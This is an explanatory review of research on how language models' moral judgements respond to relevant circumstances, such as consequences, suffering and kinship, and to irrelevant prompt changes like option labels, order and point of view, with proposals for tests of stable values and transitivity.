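Language models typically become 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break a moral rule when a story spells out the benefits, describes the victims' suffering or makes the victims relatives. They also change many of their answers when researchers alter only the labels on the options or the narrator's point of view. A model that responds to both kinds of change might be weighing the circumstances, or it might just be reacting to different text. Comparing the sizes of the two effects would help distinguish these explanations, but most studies measure only one effect, and they use different measures.

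### One hostage dilemma in four versions

In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took 302 dilemmas from an existing collection, MoralChoice. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which breaks a common moral rule such as "do not kill". They used GPT-4o to write up to three more versions of each dilemma and named the result Contextual MoralChoice.

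In one base story, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and killing the gang's leader is the only way to save them.

| Version | What changes in the hostage story | Dilemmas with this version |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 |
| Suffering | The hostages scream and beg for help on a recording | 138 |
| Family | The hostages are your family | 178 |

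Sauter and Schirmer wanted to change the emphasis without changing what the actions would lead to. The hostage story does not fully meet this aim, because it adds the benefit of preventing the gang's further crimes, which the base version never mentions. Some of the shift for consequences may therefore be a response to this added benefit rather than to the change in emphasis.

The researchers put every version to each model in three question formats, with the two actions in both orders, ten times each. This gave 60 answers per version, and averaging them cancels out any habit of picking "A" or the first option. They then calculated the contextual preference shift, which is a condition shift in the probability of a choice:

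shift = P(break the rule, changed version) − P(break the rule, base version)

They calculated the same measure for people, who answered 20 of the dilemmas. People chose to break the rule 56.8% of the time in the base versions and 69% of the time in the family versions, a shift of about 12 percentage points.

Most of the models' shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15, and nearly all were towards breaking the rule. Models that mostly obeyed the rules in the base versions shifted about as much as more permissive ones. Newer versions of Llama and DeepSeek were more sensitive than older ones, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive. Reasoning mode made little difference to GPT-5.1, which shifted by 0.053 for consequences, 0.037 for suffering and 0.047 for family without it, and by 0.062, 0.031 and 0.033 with it.

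All three versions were meant to favour breaking the rule. None adds a reason to obey it, such as the leader having young children, or an irrelevant clause of the same length. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes. The consequences and suffering versions are on average 10 to 12 words longer than the base stories, and perhaps any extra detail about the people who need help makes breaking the rule look better. The family version is some evidence against this explanation, because it adds only a word or two and still changed most models' judgements.

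### What moves people and what moves models

| Version | Shift in people | Average shift in models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| Suffering | 0.105 | 0.06 |
| Family | 0.122 | 0.05 |

The models' averages come from the published figures for the 108 dilemmas that have all three versions. People responded most to family ties and least to consequences, and models did the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, responding more to suffering and family ties than to consequences.

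The order of the three human shifts is uncertain because only 132 people took part and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely: 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, 0.04 to 0.18 for suffering and 0.05 to 0.19 for family. The models' averages for suffering and family are near the bottom of the human intervals but not clearly below them. Most participants were Europeans under 35, and the instructions were to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that quick judgements favour emotion and family ties, while weighing consequences takes more deliberation.

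Models may also respond less to family ties because the story is about "your family" and a language model doesn't have one. The older dilemmas in which "you" will die had the same problem.

Some of the larger differences between people and models were in individual dilemmas. In a story about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm shifted people's judgements moderately, while some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. In stories where someone had received an explicit order, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three changes shifted people's judgements a lot but barely affected the models' judgements. The researchers suspect that models trained to follow instructions treat an order inside a story as binding.

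### Agreeing on the base case but not on the shift

Sauter and Schirmer also compared models with people dilemma by dilemma. They counted a model as agreeing with people on a base story if both favoured breaking the rule, both favoured obeying it, or both were close to evenly split. For each version, they calculated the correlation between the model's and people's shifts across the 20 dilemmas.

| Model | Agreement on base stories | Correlation of shifts: consequences | Suffering | Family |
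|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small model from 2023, agreed with people on only about a third of the base stories, but its shifts for consequences and suffering followed people's more closely than any other model's in the table did.

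The two measures can differ because agreement depends on a respondent's initial answer and the shift depends on how much that answer changes. Suppose that 35% of people would kill the gang leader in the base story and a model would do so 2% of the time. Both favour the rule, so they agree. If the hostages become family, the figure for people might rise to 60% because many were already torn, while the model's might rise only to 3% because nearly all its answers favoured the rule. People were split between 30/70 and 70/30 on 60% of the base stories. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models were that evenly split on at most 20%.

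Agreement on base stories and agreement on shifts seem moderately linked in the researchers' figures, although the researchers conclude that the two are "largely detached". If we average each model's three correlations, that average correlates at about 0.6 with agreement on the base stories across the 22 models. Agreement on the base stories therefore helps predict agreement on shifts, but not reliably for any particular model.

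The low correlations are also weak evidence that models and people respond to different dilemmas. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to be above about 0.45 to differ reliably from zero, and only six of the 66 published correlations are. Each participant saw only one of the four versions of a dilemma, so each human shift is a difference between two groups of about 33 people. Its standard error is about 0.12, as large as the average shift, so even a model that matched human judgement perfectly would not correlate very highly with these data.

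### Steering a model's sensitivity

Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control how much Llama 3.1 8B responded to the added circumstances. They used activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it processes a prompt.

The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of each base story and each changed story, and took the difference between them. They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas to get a direction for each kind of circumstance, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. They then added a multiple of that direction, from −5 to +5, to the hidden states at one layer while the model read 32 other dilemmas.

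In a linear fit to the results, the shift for consequences was 0.089 without steering and rose by 0.022 for each unit of steering, from about −0.02 at −5 to about 0.20 at +5. Steering in the other two directions had similar effects. Scores on general tests of knowledge, language and ethics fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

However, the researchers measured these shifts by comparing the model's steered answer to the changed story with its unsteered answer to the base story. When they steered the model on the base stories instead, it also became more willing to break the rule, by almost the same amount per unit.

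| Direction | Effect per unit on changed stories | Effect per unit on base stories |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Suffering | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Family | 0.017 | 0.020 |

Anyone who deployed a steered model would presumably steer it on every story, so both probabilities would move together and the gap between them would hardly change. The method seems to control how likely the model is to break rules in general, with little evidence that it controls how much consequences, suffering or family affect the model's judgements. This may be because the researchers built the directions by giving the most weight to dilemmas where the model moved towards breaking the rule.

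### "Case 1" and "Case 2", or "(A)" and "(B)"

Changes that have nothing to do with the moral question can also alter a model's choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, studied this with Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model decides which of two groups should die. The groups can differ in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status.

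An earlier study by Takemoto used such dilemmas to estimate several models' preferences. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had labelled the option favouring the larger group "Case 1" about 75% of the time, and had done the same with the option favouring pets over people. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer large groups and pets. Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences almost entirely reversed when they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", because the model then nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

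The researchers balanced the options, generated new dilemmas and tested four open models with 16 forms of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that differed from the answer to the original prompt, for three of the models.

| Change to the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the options "(A)" and "(B)" | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Swap the order of the two outcomes | 78 | 43 | 19 |
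| Swap only the labels, so that "Case 2" comes first | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Put double bars between the parts of the prompt | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Ask which case is better "for you" | 11 | 36 | 14 |

Mistral changed 78% of its answers when the outcomes swapped places. A tendency to choose by position fits this result better than Oh and Demberg's explanation, a preference for one label, because swapping only the labels changed just 10% of answers. Some of the smaller figures may be mostly due to chance, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6.

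Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in 12.6% of dilemmas, and the other three models did so in 1.3% or fewer. This is a demanding test. The 15 alternative prompts changed about 21% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers on average. If those changes had been independent, it would have given the same answer to every prompt in only about 3% of dilemmas, so its judgements must have been much steadier on some dilemmas than on others.

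Answers were steadier in dilemmas where most people would see a clear reason to choose one side. Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas for each factor, in which the groups differed in that factor alone. They compared three answers at a time, one to the original prompt and two to altered versions. A model that guessed would give mismatched answers in 75% of dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B gave mismatched answers in 16% of dilemmas about people and pets, 22% of those about numbers, 59% of those about age and 70% of those about sex.

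Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason reliably about moral dilemmas. This seems fair for the smaller models. But the larger model had to choose between killing men and killing women, with no option to call them equal, so it is not surprising that something arbitrary decided its answer. In the kidney stories, models could leave the decision to chance, and most did. Relabelling that option changed their choices much less than Oh and Demberg's results would suggest.

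The researchers also gave the models an easy choice between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% of the time with letters, so it could follow the task. The models all date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a study from January 2026, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that people had answered, with the same options in the same format. Using the same questions and format makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it lets a model's preference for an option's position or label affect the result, so the researchers looked for such preferences in a supplementary analysis.

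### Answering "no" and doing nothing

The wording of the question can matter as much as the labels. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which either gave advice or imitated a participant.

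The first study compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, the models also showed a stronger omission bias, which is a tendency to prefer doing nothing to acting.

A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not. Rephrasing a question could therefore change the decision even when the action was the same.

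A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a tendency to answer "no", because answering "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" also favours doing nothing. Asking the question both ways separates them. Suppose a model favours reporting 30% of the time when asked "Should I report my colleague?" and 50% of the time when asked "Should I keep quiet?" The average of 40% shows a mild preference for inaction. Half the difference, 10 percentage points, is the effect of the tendency to answer "no", which lowers the first figure and raises the second.

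A study that used only the first question would find that 30% favoured reporting and would overstate the preference for inaction. Question wording may also partly explain the models' passivity in older trolley-style dilemmas, which often used a yes-or-no question about whether acting was permissible.

### The same quarrel from another point of view

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed both the stories and the instructions. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which Reddit users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

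Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence. Two changed the point of view, one to a neutral first-person account without the forum's slang and the other to a third-person account. The other six added a sentence meant to shift blame. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

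Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the models the unchanged posts three times, to see how often verdicts change by chance.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| Surface details | 7.5% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |

Surface edits therefore had little effect beyond chance, while changing the point of view had a clear effect. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but changed with the point of view. Verdicts were least stable where models had concluded that no one was at fault, and they changed more often on posts where the models' repeated answers already varied.

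The researchers adapted the instructions to suit each format, so the change in point of view was not quite a change of wording alone. Part of the effect may also have a reasonable explanation. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a careful reader might trust a first-person account less than a neutral report of the same events.

The researchers next took 1,200 of the original and rewritten posts and varied only the instructions. For example, they asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions into the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's message. When every prompt required a verdict from the fixed list, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers also included a prompt with no instructions, all three verdicts matched in 35.7% of cases.

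Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than anything else they changed. But they chose these 1,200 posts so that each of four verdicts was equally common, including "no one at fault", the verdict most easily changed. The 32.4% of verdicts that differed therefore can't be compared directly with the 24.3% for point of view, which comes from the full set of posts. The 35.7% figure has a further weakness, because another model had to sort the free-form replies into verdicts. When two people sorted a sample chosen to include ambiguous replies, they agreed on only 66% of them.

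### Why the sizes are hard to compare

A shift measures only the net change in one direction, while a rate of changed answers includes every change. Sauter and Schirmer's shifts of 5 to 15 points therefore can't be compared directly with the 20% of answers that Llama 3.1 70B changed when its options became "(A)" and "(B)", and the two figures don't show that labels matter more than moral circumstances. These invented results for 100 dilemmas show the difference between the two measures.

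| | Answers that change towards breaking the rule | Answers that change towards obeying it | Shift | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages become family | 12 | 2 | 0.10 | 14% |
| The options swap places | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20% |

A change that affects many answers can have a shift of zero if the effects cancel out. Sauter and Schirmer make this more likely for changes of format by averaging over question formats and orders before calculating the shift. The averaging gives a better estimate of how a circumstance affects a model, but it doesn't show how often the model's answer would change for someone who asks only once.

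The studies also used different models, and their dilemmas were not equally hard. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison of surface edits with changes in point of view is the most useful because it uses the same models, stories and measure for both. A similar comparison for added circumstances would give one set of models three versions of the hostage story, with a relative, an irrelevant sentence or new labels, and report the shift and the changed answers for each.

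### Judging while angry or disgusted

An emotion with an unrelated cause should not affect a moral verdict. For example, a judge who is angry about the traffic should not punish a defendant more because of it. Yet experiments have found that unrelated anger makes people blame others more. Some have also found that disgust makes people harsher, though researchers dispute how reliable this effect is.

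Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for these effects in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They induced emotions either by prompting the model to pretend to feel them or by using a form of activation steering, in which they added to the hidden states a direction that separates, for example, angry texts from neutral ones.

For disgust, the models rated stories about cruelty, cheating and "impure" acts, such as a man cooking and eating his dog after a car has killed it. Disgust reliably raised their condemnation score, which was the average of their ratings for wrongness and deserved punishment. The models still condemned acts more strongly when they rated them as more harmful, so disgust mostly made them harsher in general and did not replace harm as a consideration.

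For anger, the stories were about negligence or wrongdoing, such as a salesman who sells a car he knows is defective. Models rated whether the person should be blamed and whether the punishment should be severe. Adding anger to the hidden states tended to increase both ratings when reasoning mode was on, but in some models the effect weakened, disappeared or reversed when it was off.

So reasoning did not help these models set the emotion aside. Tak and colleagues suggest that it lets a model justify the emotion it has been given. The added direction affects every word the model writes, so a model that reasons first will produce angry reasoning and then base its answer on it. This may not hold for larger models, since most of those tested had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

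The results from prompts are harder to interpret. In one published example, about choosing between two sums of money, a model told to feel fear first noted that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened person, then worked out what such a person would choose. A model that does this is playing a role as instructed, and its answers may reveal nothing about how stable its own judgements are. Olmo 3's answers often barely changed in response to prompts about anger but shifted clearly when the researchers changed its hidden states, so the two methods evidently do not measure the same thing.

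In this experiment, a model that resembles people more is also less stable. The shift is useful if we want models to predict how an angry jury would decide, but it is a fault if we want them to advise the jury.

### Reasons on one view, distractions on another

Labels and option order are irrelevant on any moral view, and whether a patient knew about a risk is relevant on most. Many of the changes described here are relevant on some views but not others.

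| Added detail | It is a reason if | It is a distraction if |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are your family | People owe more to their relatives | Every life counts equally |
| The hostages are screaming | It shows that they are suffering more than a reader would assume | The reader already knew how much they were suffering |
| The narrator has reacted this way before | A repeated fault deserves more blame | The question is only about this quarrel |
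| Most people the narrator asked say it was an overreaction | They know things that the story leaves out | They are only repeating a popular opinion |

The last two are among the sentences that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to the Reddit posts. Both made models blame the narrator more, as expected. Sentences in which the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong often increased the blame instead of reducing it. The researchers treat all these sentences as tests of how easily a model can be manipulated, but a sentence saying that someone has behaved badly before also gives the reader information about that person.

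Kinship is the clearest case of disagreement. A strict utilitarian, who wants the best outcome for everyone affected, would not care whether the hostages are the reader's family. To a utilitarian, the models' average shift of 0.05 for family is a small error, and people's shift of 0.12 is a larger one. Many other people would think that parents who feel no stronger duty to their own children than to strangers misunderstand what it means to be a parent. On that view, the models may shift too little.

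Whether a model should take such circumstances into account can also depend on what it is for. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a model used in law might need to ignore them, while a personal assistant might need to share its user's loyalties. Similarly, a judge should step aside when his brother is on trial, but we don't usually expect their sister to be impartial when she chooses whom to visit in prison.

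Vivid description is more complicated because it can both inform and distract. Someone who reads only that hostages "have been kidnapped" may not think about what that is like, and a description of their screams might correct this. But it could also lead the reader to neglect other victims who are described more briefly. Researchers could try to separate these effects by describing everyone's suffering equally vividly, including that of the person the rule protects. If a model still shifted towards killing the gang leader after reading about the leader's terror too, one-sided vividness could not fully explain the shift.

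Sauter and Schirmer describe the models' sensitivity as mimicry of patterns in text, without real moral discernment. Their results are compatible with this but do not establish it, because a model that cared about family and one that had only learned that stories about family end in rule-breaking would have shifted in the same direction.

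## Stable values or prompt framing: how the two can be told apart

A judge with stable values should change the verdict when the relevant facts change. For example, we expect a milder judgement of a driver who crashed because of a first, unforeseeable seizure than of a drunk driver. So a model that blames a patient less when the patient did not know about a risk may be applying stable values, or it may only be reacting to the words "did not know".

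Comparing a model's answers with people's does not show whether its values are stable either. Someone who always wants patients to have equal chances will disagree with most people about whether smoking should affect who gets a kidney, but their judgements may still be consistent. And if people split evenly on a dilemma, a model that answers at random will match that split. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) therefore proposes measuring moral competence by the structure of a model's judgements, without a human baseline.

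### Five tests

| Test | What researchers do | Result that would count against a stable value |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Change the labels, order or wording but keep the facts | Verdicts change more often than when the same prompt is repeated |
| Direction | Change one relevant fact in many stories | The fact raises blame in some stories and lowers it in others, and nothing in the stories explains why |
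| Transfer | Apply the same moral reason in a new setting | Ignorance excuses patients but not drivers or employers in similar positions |
| Coherence | Compare several judgements with one another | The judgements cannot all fit one set of priorities |
| Ratings and choices | Ask for a rating in one session and a decision in another | The model chooses what it rates as unfair |

A model that answers "neutral" to every question passes the invariance test, because its judgements never change. Passing is therefore informative only if the model also responds to relevant facts.

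The direction test requires researchers to decide in advance which way a fact should count. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous is more to blame for prescribing it carelessly, but a patient who knows this gives more valid consent to taking it, so a model that treats knowledge differently in these two cases is not inconsistent.

A test of transfer is harder when the scenarios differ more. Hosseini and colleagues found similar patterns in stories about kidneys, lung cancer and hip replacements, but each story had two patients, one of whom smoked, and the questions were nearly the same. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a wider range of cases that vary in both the kind of moral concern and the social setting. It tests whether a model identifies the same morally relevant features when irrelevant details change, which doesn't require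 deciding which verdict is correct.

### Can a model's judgements form a ranking?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the coherence of models' moral judgements by asking which of two wrongs was worse. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A should be worse than C. Without this property, called transitivity, the three wrongs cannot be ranked.

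Here are three of the study's vignettes:

- Emotional care: a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog.
- Loyalty: a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product.
- Authority: a staff member talks loudly and interrupts the mayor's speech.

A model might judge the boy worse than the general because the boy hurts somebody, and the general worse than the staff member because a general has more influence. It might then judge the staff member worse than the boy because an adult should know better. Each reason is sensible, but together the judgements form a cycle. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both produced a cycle among these three vignettes, whichever vignette came first in each pair.

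A model that answered at random would avoid a cycle among three wrongs 75% of the time, because six of the eight possible sets of answers to the three pairs are rankings. Wasson and colleagues used seven wrongs at a time, which is a much harder test. Seven wrongs form 21 pairs, with 2,097,152 possible sets of answers, of which only 5,040 (0.24%) are rankings.

The seven wrongs came from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. Each vignette was one sentence about a violation of physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers made six sets of seven vignettes, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders.

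They told each model to reply only with the number of the worse situation. They then read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first word, instead of collecting repeated answers. This ruled out reasoning mode and Claude, which does not provide these probabilities. They tested five models between January and April 2026.

### Three standards for a ranking

Because the models' choices were probabilities, Wasson and colleagues needed a rule for when they counted as a ranking. They used three standards.

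- **Majority:** one ranking predicts the more likely answer to every pair.
- **High certainty:** one ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 90%.
- **Mixture:** the model may draw on several rankings, as long as each is transitive.

The mixture standard sets a limit on the probabilities. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so:

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

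A model that always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, meets the majority standard but fails the mixture standard. A model that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. It fails the majority standard but meets the mixture standard, because every ranking it uses is transitive.

| Model | Majority | High certainty | Mixture |
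|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Each model has 12 results, one for each set of vignettes in each order. There was a majority ranking in 36 of the 60 cases. Coin-tossing would produce one in only about 0.14 of the 60 cases, so this is strong evidence that the choices had some order, although Wasson and colleagues emphasise how weak and unstable the rankings were.

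The other two standards are very demanding. A judge with perfectly stable values will still fail the high-certainty standard if they think two wrongs are about equally bad. Llama 4's one result that met the high-certainty standard failed the mixture standard. A decisive model can easily fail the mixture standard, because if it chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 98% of the time to pass.

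### When the pairs change places

Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the cyclic preferences that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This figure counts a swap between two neighbouring wrongs the same as a complete reversal, and the published rankings show that the size of the change varied greatly between models.

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced a ranking in both orders for nine sets, and at most three of the 21 pairwise judgements in each set changed. Grok, Gemini and Llama did so for five sets, and 17 to 20 of the 21 judgements changed. In one order, Grok judged running over a squirrel on purpose worse than sponsoring a bake sale for a husband's rival team, but in the other it judged the bake sale worse.

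These near-mirror images are odd. A mistake in matching the answers "1" and "2" to the reversed vignettes would produce them, and somebody could check for one using the probabilities the researchers have published. A model that always chose the first situation could also produce them, but its ranking would be much the same for every set of vignettes, and these models' rankings were not. Until somebody has checked, I would put more weight on the results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek.

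Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 results. Four of the five models then met both the majority and mixture standards, with almost the same ranking. Physical care came first and loyalty last, as they did for most people in an earlier study. But people had rated the physical-care vignette as more severe than the loyalty vignette in every set, so the ranking may reflect these particular stories rather than the values behind them.

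The averaged ranking is identical to GPT-5.2's ranking of the fourth set in both orders, so the researchers are not quite right to call it an artefact that matched none of the models' individual rankings. Their warning about averages is still sound, because averaging conflicting answers moves the probabilities towards 50%, and a model with exactly 50% for every pair meets the mixture standard. An average can show a model's general tendency without showing what it will do in a particular case.

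Even perfectly transitive choices would be limited evidence of moral values, because a program that always chose the longer sentence would also choose transitively. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values. They leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more coherent.

### The case for a stable commitment

Hosseini and colleagues argue that models choose a lottery in the kidney stories because of a "stable normative commitment" to fair procedures. Most models preferred the lottery for every habit and treatment, and they rated it unfair to decide based on the patient's habit. Reasoning made them hold patients more responsible but did not make them favour the patient who had never had the habit.

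The researchers add that the preference was stronger in more capable models. Among the five models whose explanations they studied, the two most capable chose the lottery in 98% of trials and the three lighter ones in 72%. Most of this difference comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which chose it in 41% of trials, while the other two lighter models averaged 88%.

Models chose the lottery less often in fresh sessions, but it was still their most common choice. The earlier stories therefore seem to have strengthened the preference without creating it.

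One objection is that a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its answer. A model might choose the lottery by default and then write a justification to fit. Hosseini and colleagues can reply that their case also rests on the consistency between the ratings and choices. I think this reply succeeds, but it means the explanations add little evidence of their own.

Researchers could learn more from the explanations by changing the facts they cite. Suppose a model writes that it chose the lottery because both patients would benefit equally from a transplant. If researchers then make Patient B's prospects much worse, the model should stop choosing the lottery. If it still chooses the lottery, the reason it gave probably didn't determine its choice.

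Another objection is that fine-tuning may have taught models to avoid anything that looks like discrimination. Hosseini and colleagues accept that this training probably contributes, but reply that models call the alternative unfair instead of just abstaining, and that the gap between judgement and decision grows with reasoning. This is not a strong reply, because the same training could have taught models to call discrimination unfair and to defend that view at length.

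But the objection doesn't rule out stable values, because a model could learn them from fine-tuning, just as people can learn them from parents and teachers. To tell whether fine-tuning produced a general principle or a narrow habit of avoiding controversy, it would help to test a case where the two lead to different answers. Suppose Patient B poisoned Patient A's dinner and ate some of it by mistake, and both now need the only available kidney. A model committed to equal chances, whatever people have done, would still choose a lottery. A model that avoids controversy would probably choose Patient A, since few people would object. However, a model might also choose Patient A because it holds a narrower principle, such as ignoring only the harm that patients do to themselves.

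### Whose opinion is the model giving?

A model that takes the role of a study participant may report what it expects people to say instead of its own judgement. Hosseini and colleagues write that they prompted each model as a simulated participant, which seems to raise this problem. But their printed prompts present the story, ask who should get the kidney and ask how far the model agrees with each statement, without mentioning a participant or asking what people would think. "Participant" therefore seems to describe how the researchers organised the sessions, not a role they gave the model.

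The results also count against the objection. Most people chose Patient A, but most models chose the lottery, so if the models were predicting human answers, they did it badly. A model might still be predicting the answer people would consider respectable. The objection is stronger for studies that do assign a role, such as the whistleblower study, in which Wu and Dreher told models to answer as a German of a particular age and gender.

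Researchers could ask the same question in three ways, each in a fresh session:

- Who should get the kidney?
- Who would most people say should get the kidney?
- You are a participant in a survey. Who should get the kidney?

If the first and third answers match each other but differ from the second, the model is probably not just predicting the majority. If the third matches the second instead, the survey role changes the model's answer, and studies that assign one provide little evidence about its own judgements. If all three match, the model's own judgement may simply be the same as the majority answer it predicts. Researchers would then need a dilemma on which the two differ.

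### What two reviews ask for

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026) that existing tests do not establish competence.

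Haas and colleagues call the first of their three problems the "facsimile problem", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. They therefore want unfamiliar questions designed to expose imitation.

The second problem is that moral judgements depend on many considerations at once. Evaluators should vary both relevant and irrelevant details of the same case and check that the model distinguishes between them. For example, lying to your spouse is usually acceptable if it keeps a surprise party secret, but the day of the week makes no difference. This combines the tests of invariance and direction. Haas and colleagues also want the same scenarios presented in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same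 question in its multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

The third problem is that moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many kinds of users should be able to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Such a model should sometimes give different users different answers, which complicates the idea of stability. But the answers should change for a relevant reason, such as a user asking for advice within a religious tradition, and not because a different option is labelled "A".

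*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence published between 2020 and mid-2025. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers. Only 28 tested whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 13 tested whether users could steer a model towards a different moral outlook. Although 33 asked for justifications, none tested whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts.

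Snoswell and colleagues object to treating human opinion as the correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. Combining their opinions may not help, since the combined view can be intransitive even if each person's view is consistent. For example, if three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

They would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Evaluators would still need a standard for deciding which verdicts are unacceptable, so this only partly solves the problem of moral disagreement. But people who disagree about whether smokers should have equal priority for a kidney can still agree that changing the option labels should not affect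 who gets it.

### Crossing knowledge with wording

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could show whether a model treats ignorance as an excuse or reacts to a particular phrase. Researchers could combine the three knowledge conditions from the kidney study with four wordings that state the same facts. One version might use "did not know", another "had never heard", and the other two might reorder the sentences or answer options.

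Researchers would need several stories, for example three each about health, driving, work and family. Presenting each of these 12 stories in 12 conditions would take 144 prompts. With 20 answers to each prompt, every model would give 2,880 ratings. Each rating should come from a fresh session so that the model cannot compare conditions.

The most important result is the interaction between knowledge and wording, which measures how much the condition shift changes from one wording to another:

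interaction = shift with wording 2 − shift with wording 1

Here are some invented fault ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Model | Wording | Knowledge | No-access | Condition shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1: "knew" or "did not know" | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| A | 2: "had heard" or "had never heard" | 4.4 | 2.4 | −2.0 |
| B | 1: "knew" or "did not know" | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 2: "had heard" or "had never heard" | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

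For Model A, the interaction is −2.0 − (−2.0) = 0. The second wording lowers both ratings by 0.6 points, so the model is not completely invariant, but ignorance has the same effect under both wordings. For Model B, the interaction is −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8, because ignorance lowers its rating by 2.0 points under the first wording but only 0.2 under the second. An experiment with only the first wording could not distinguish the two models, and averaging Model B's shifts to −1.1 would hide the difference between wordings.

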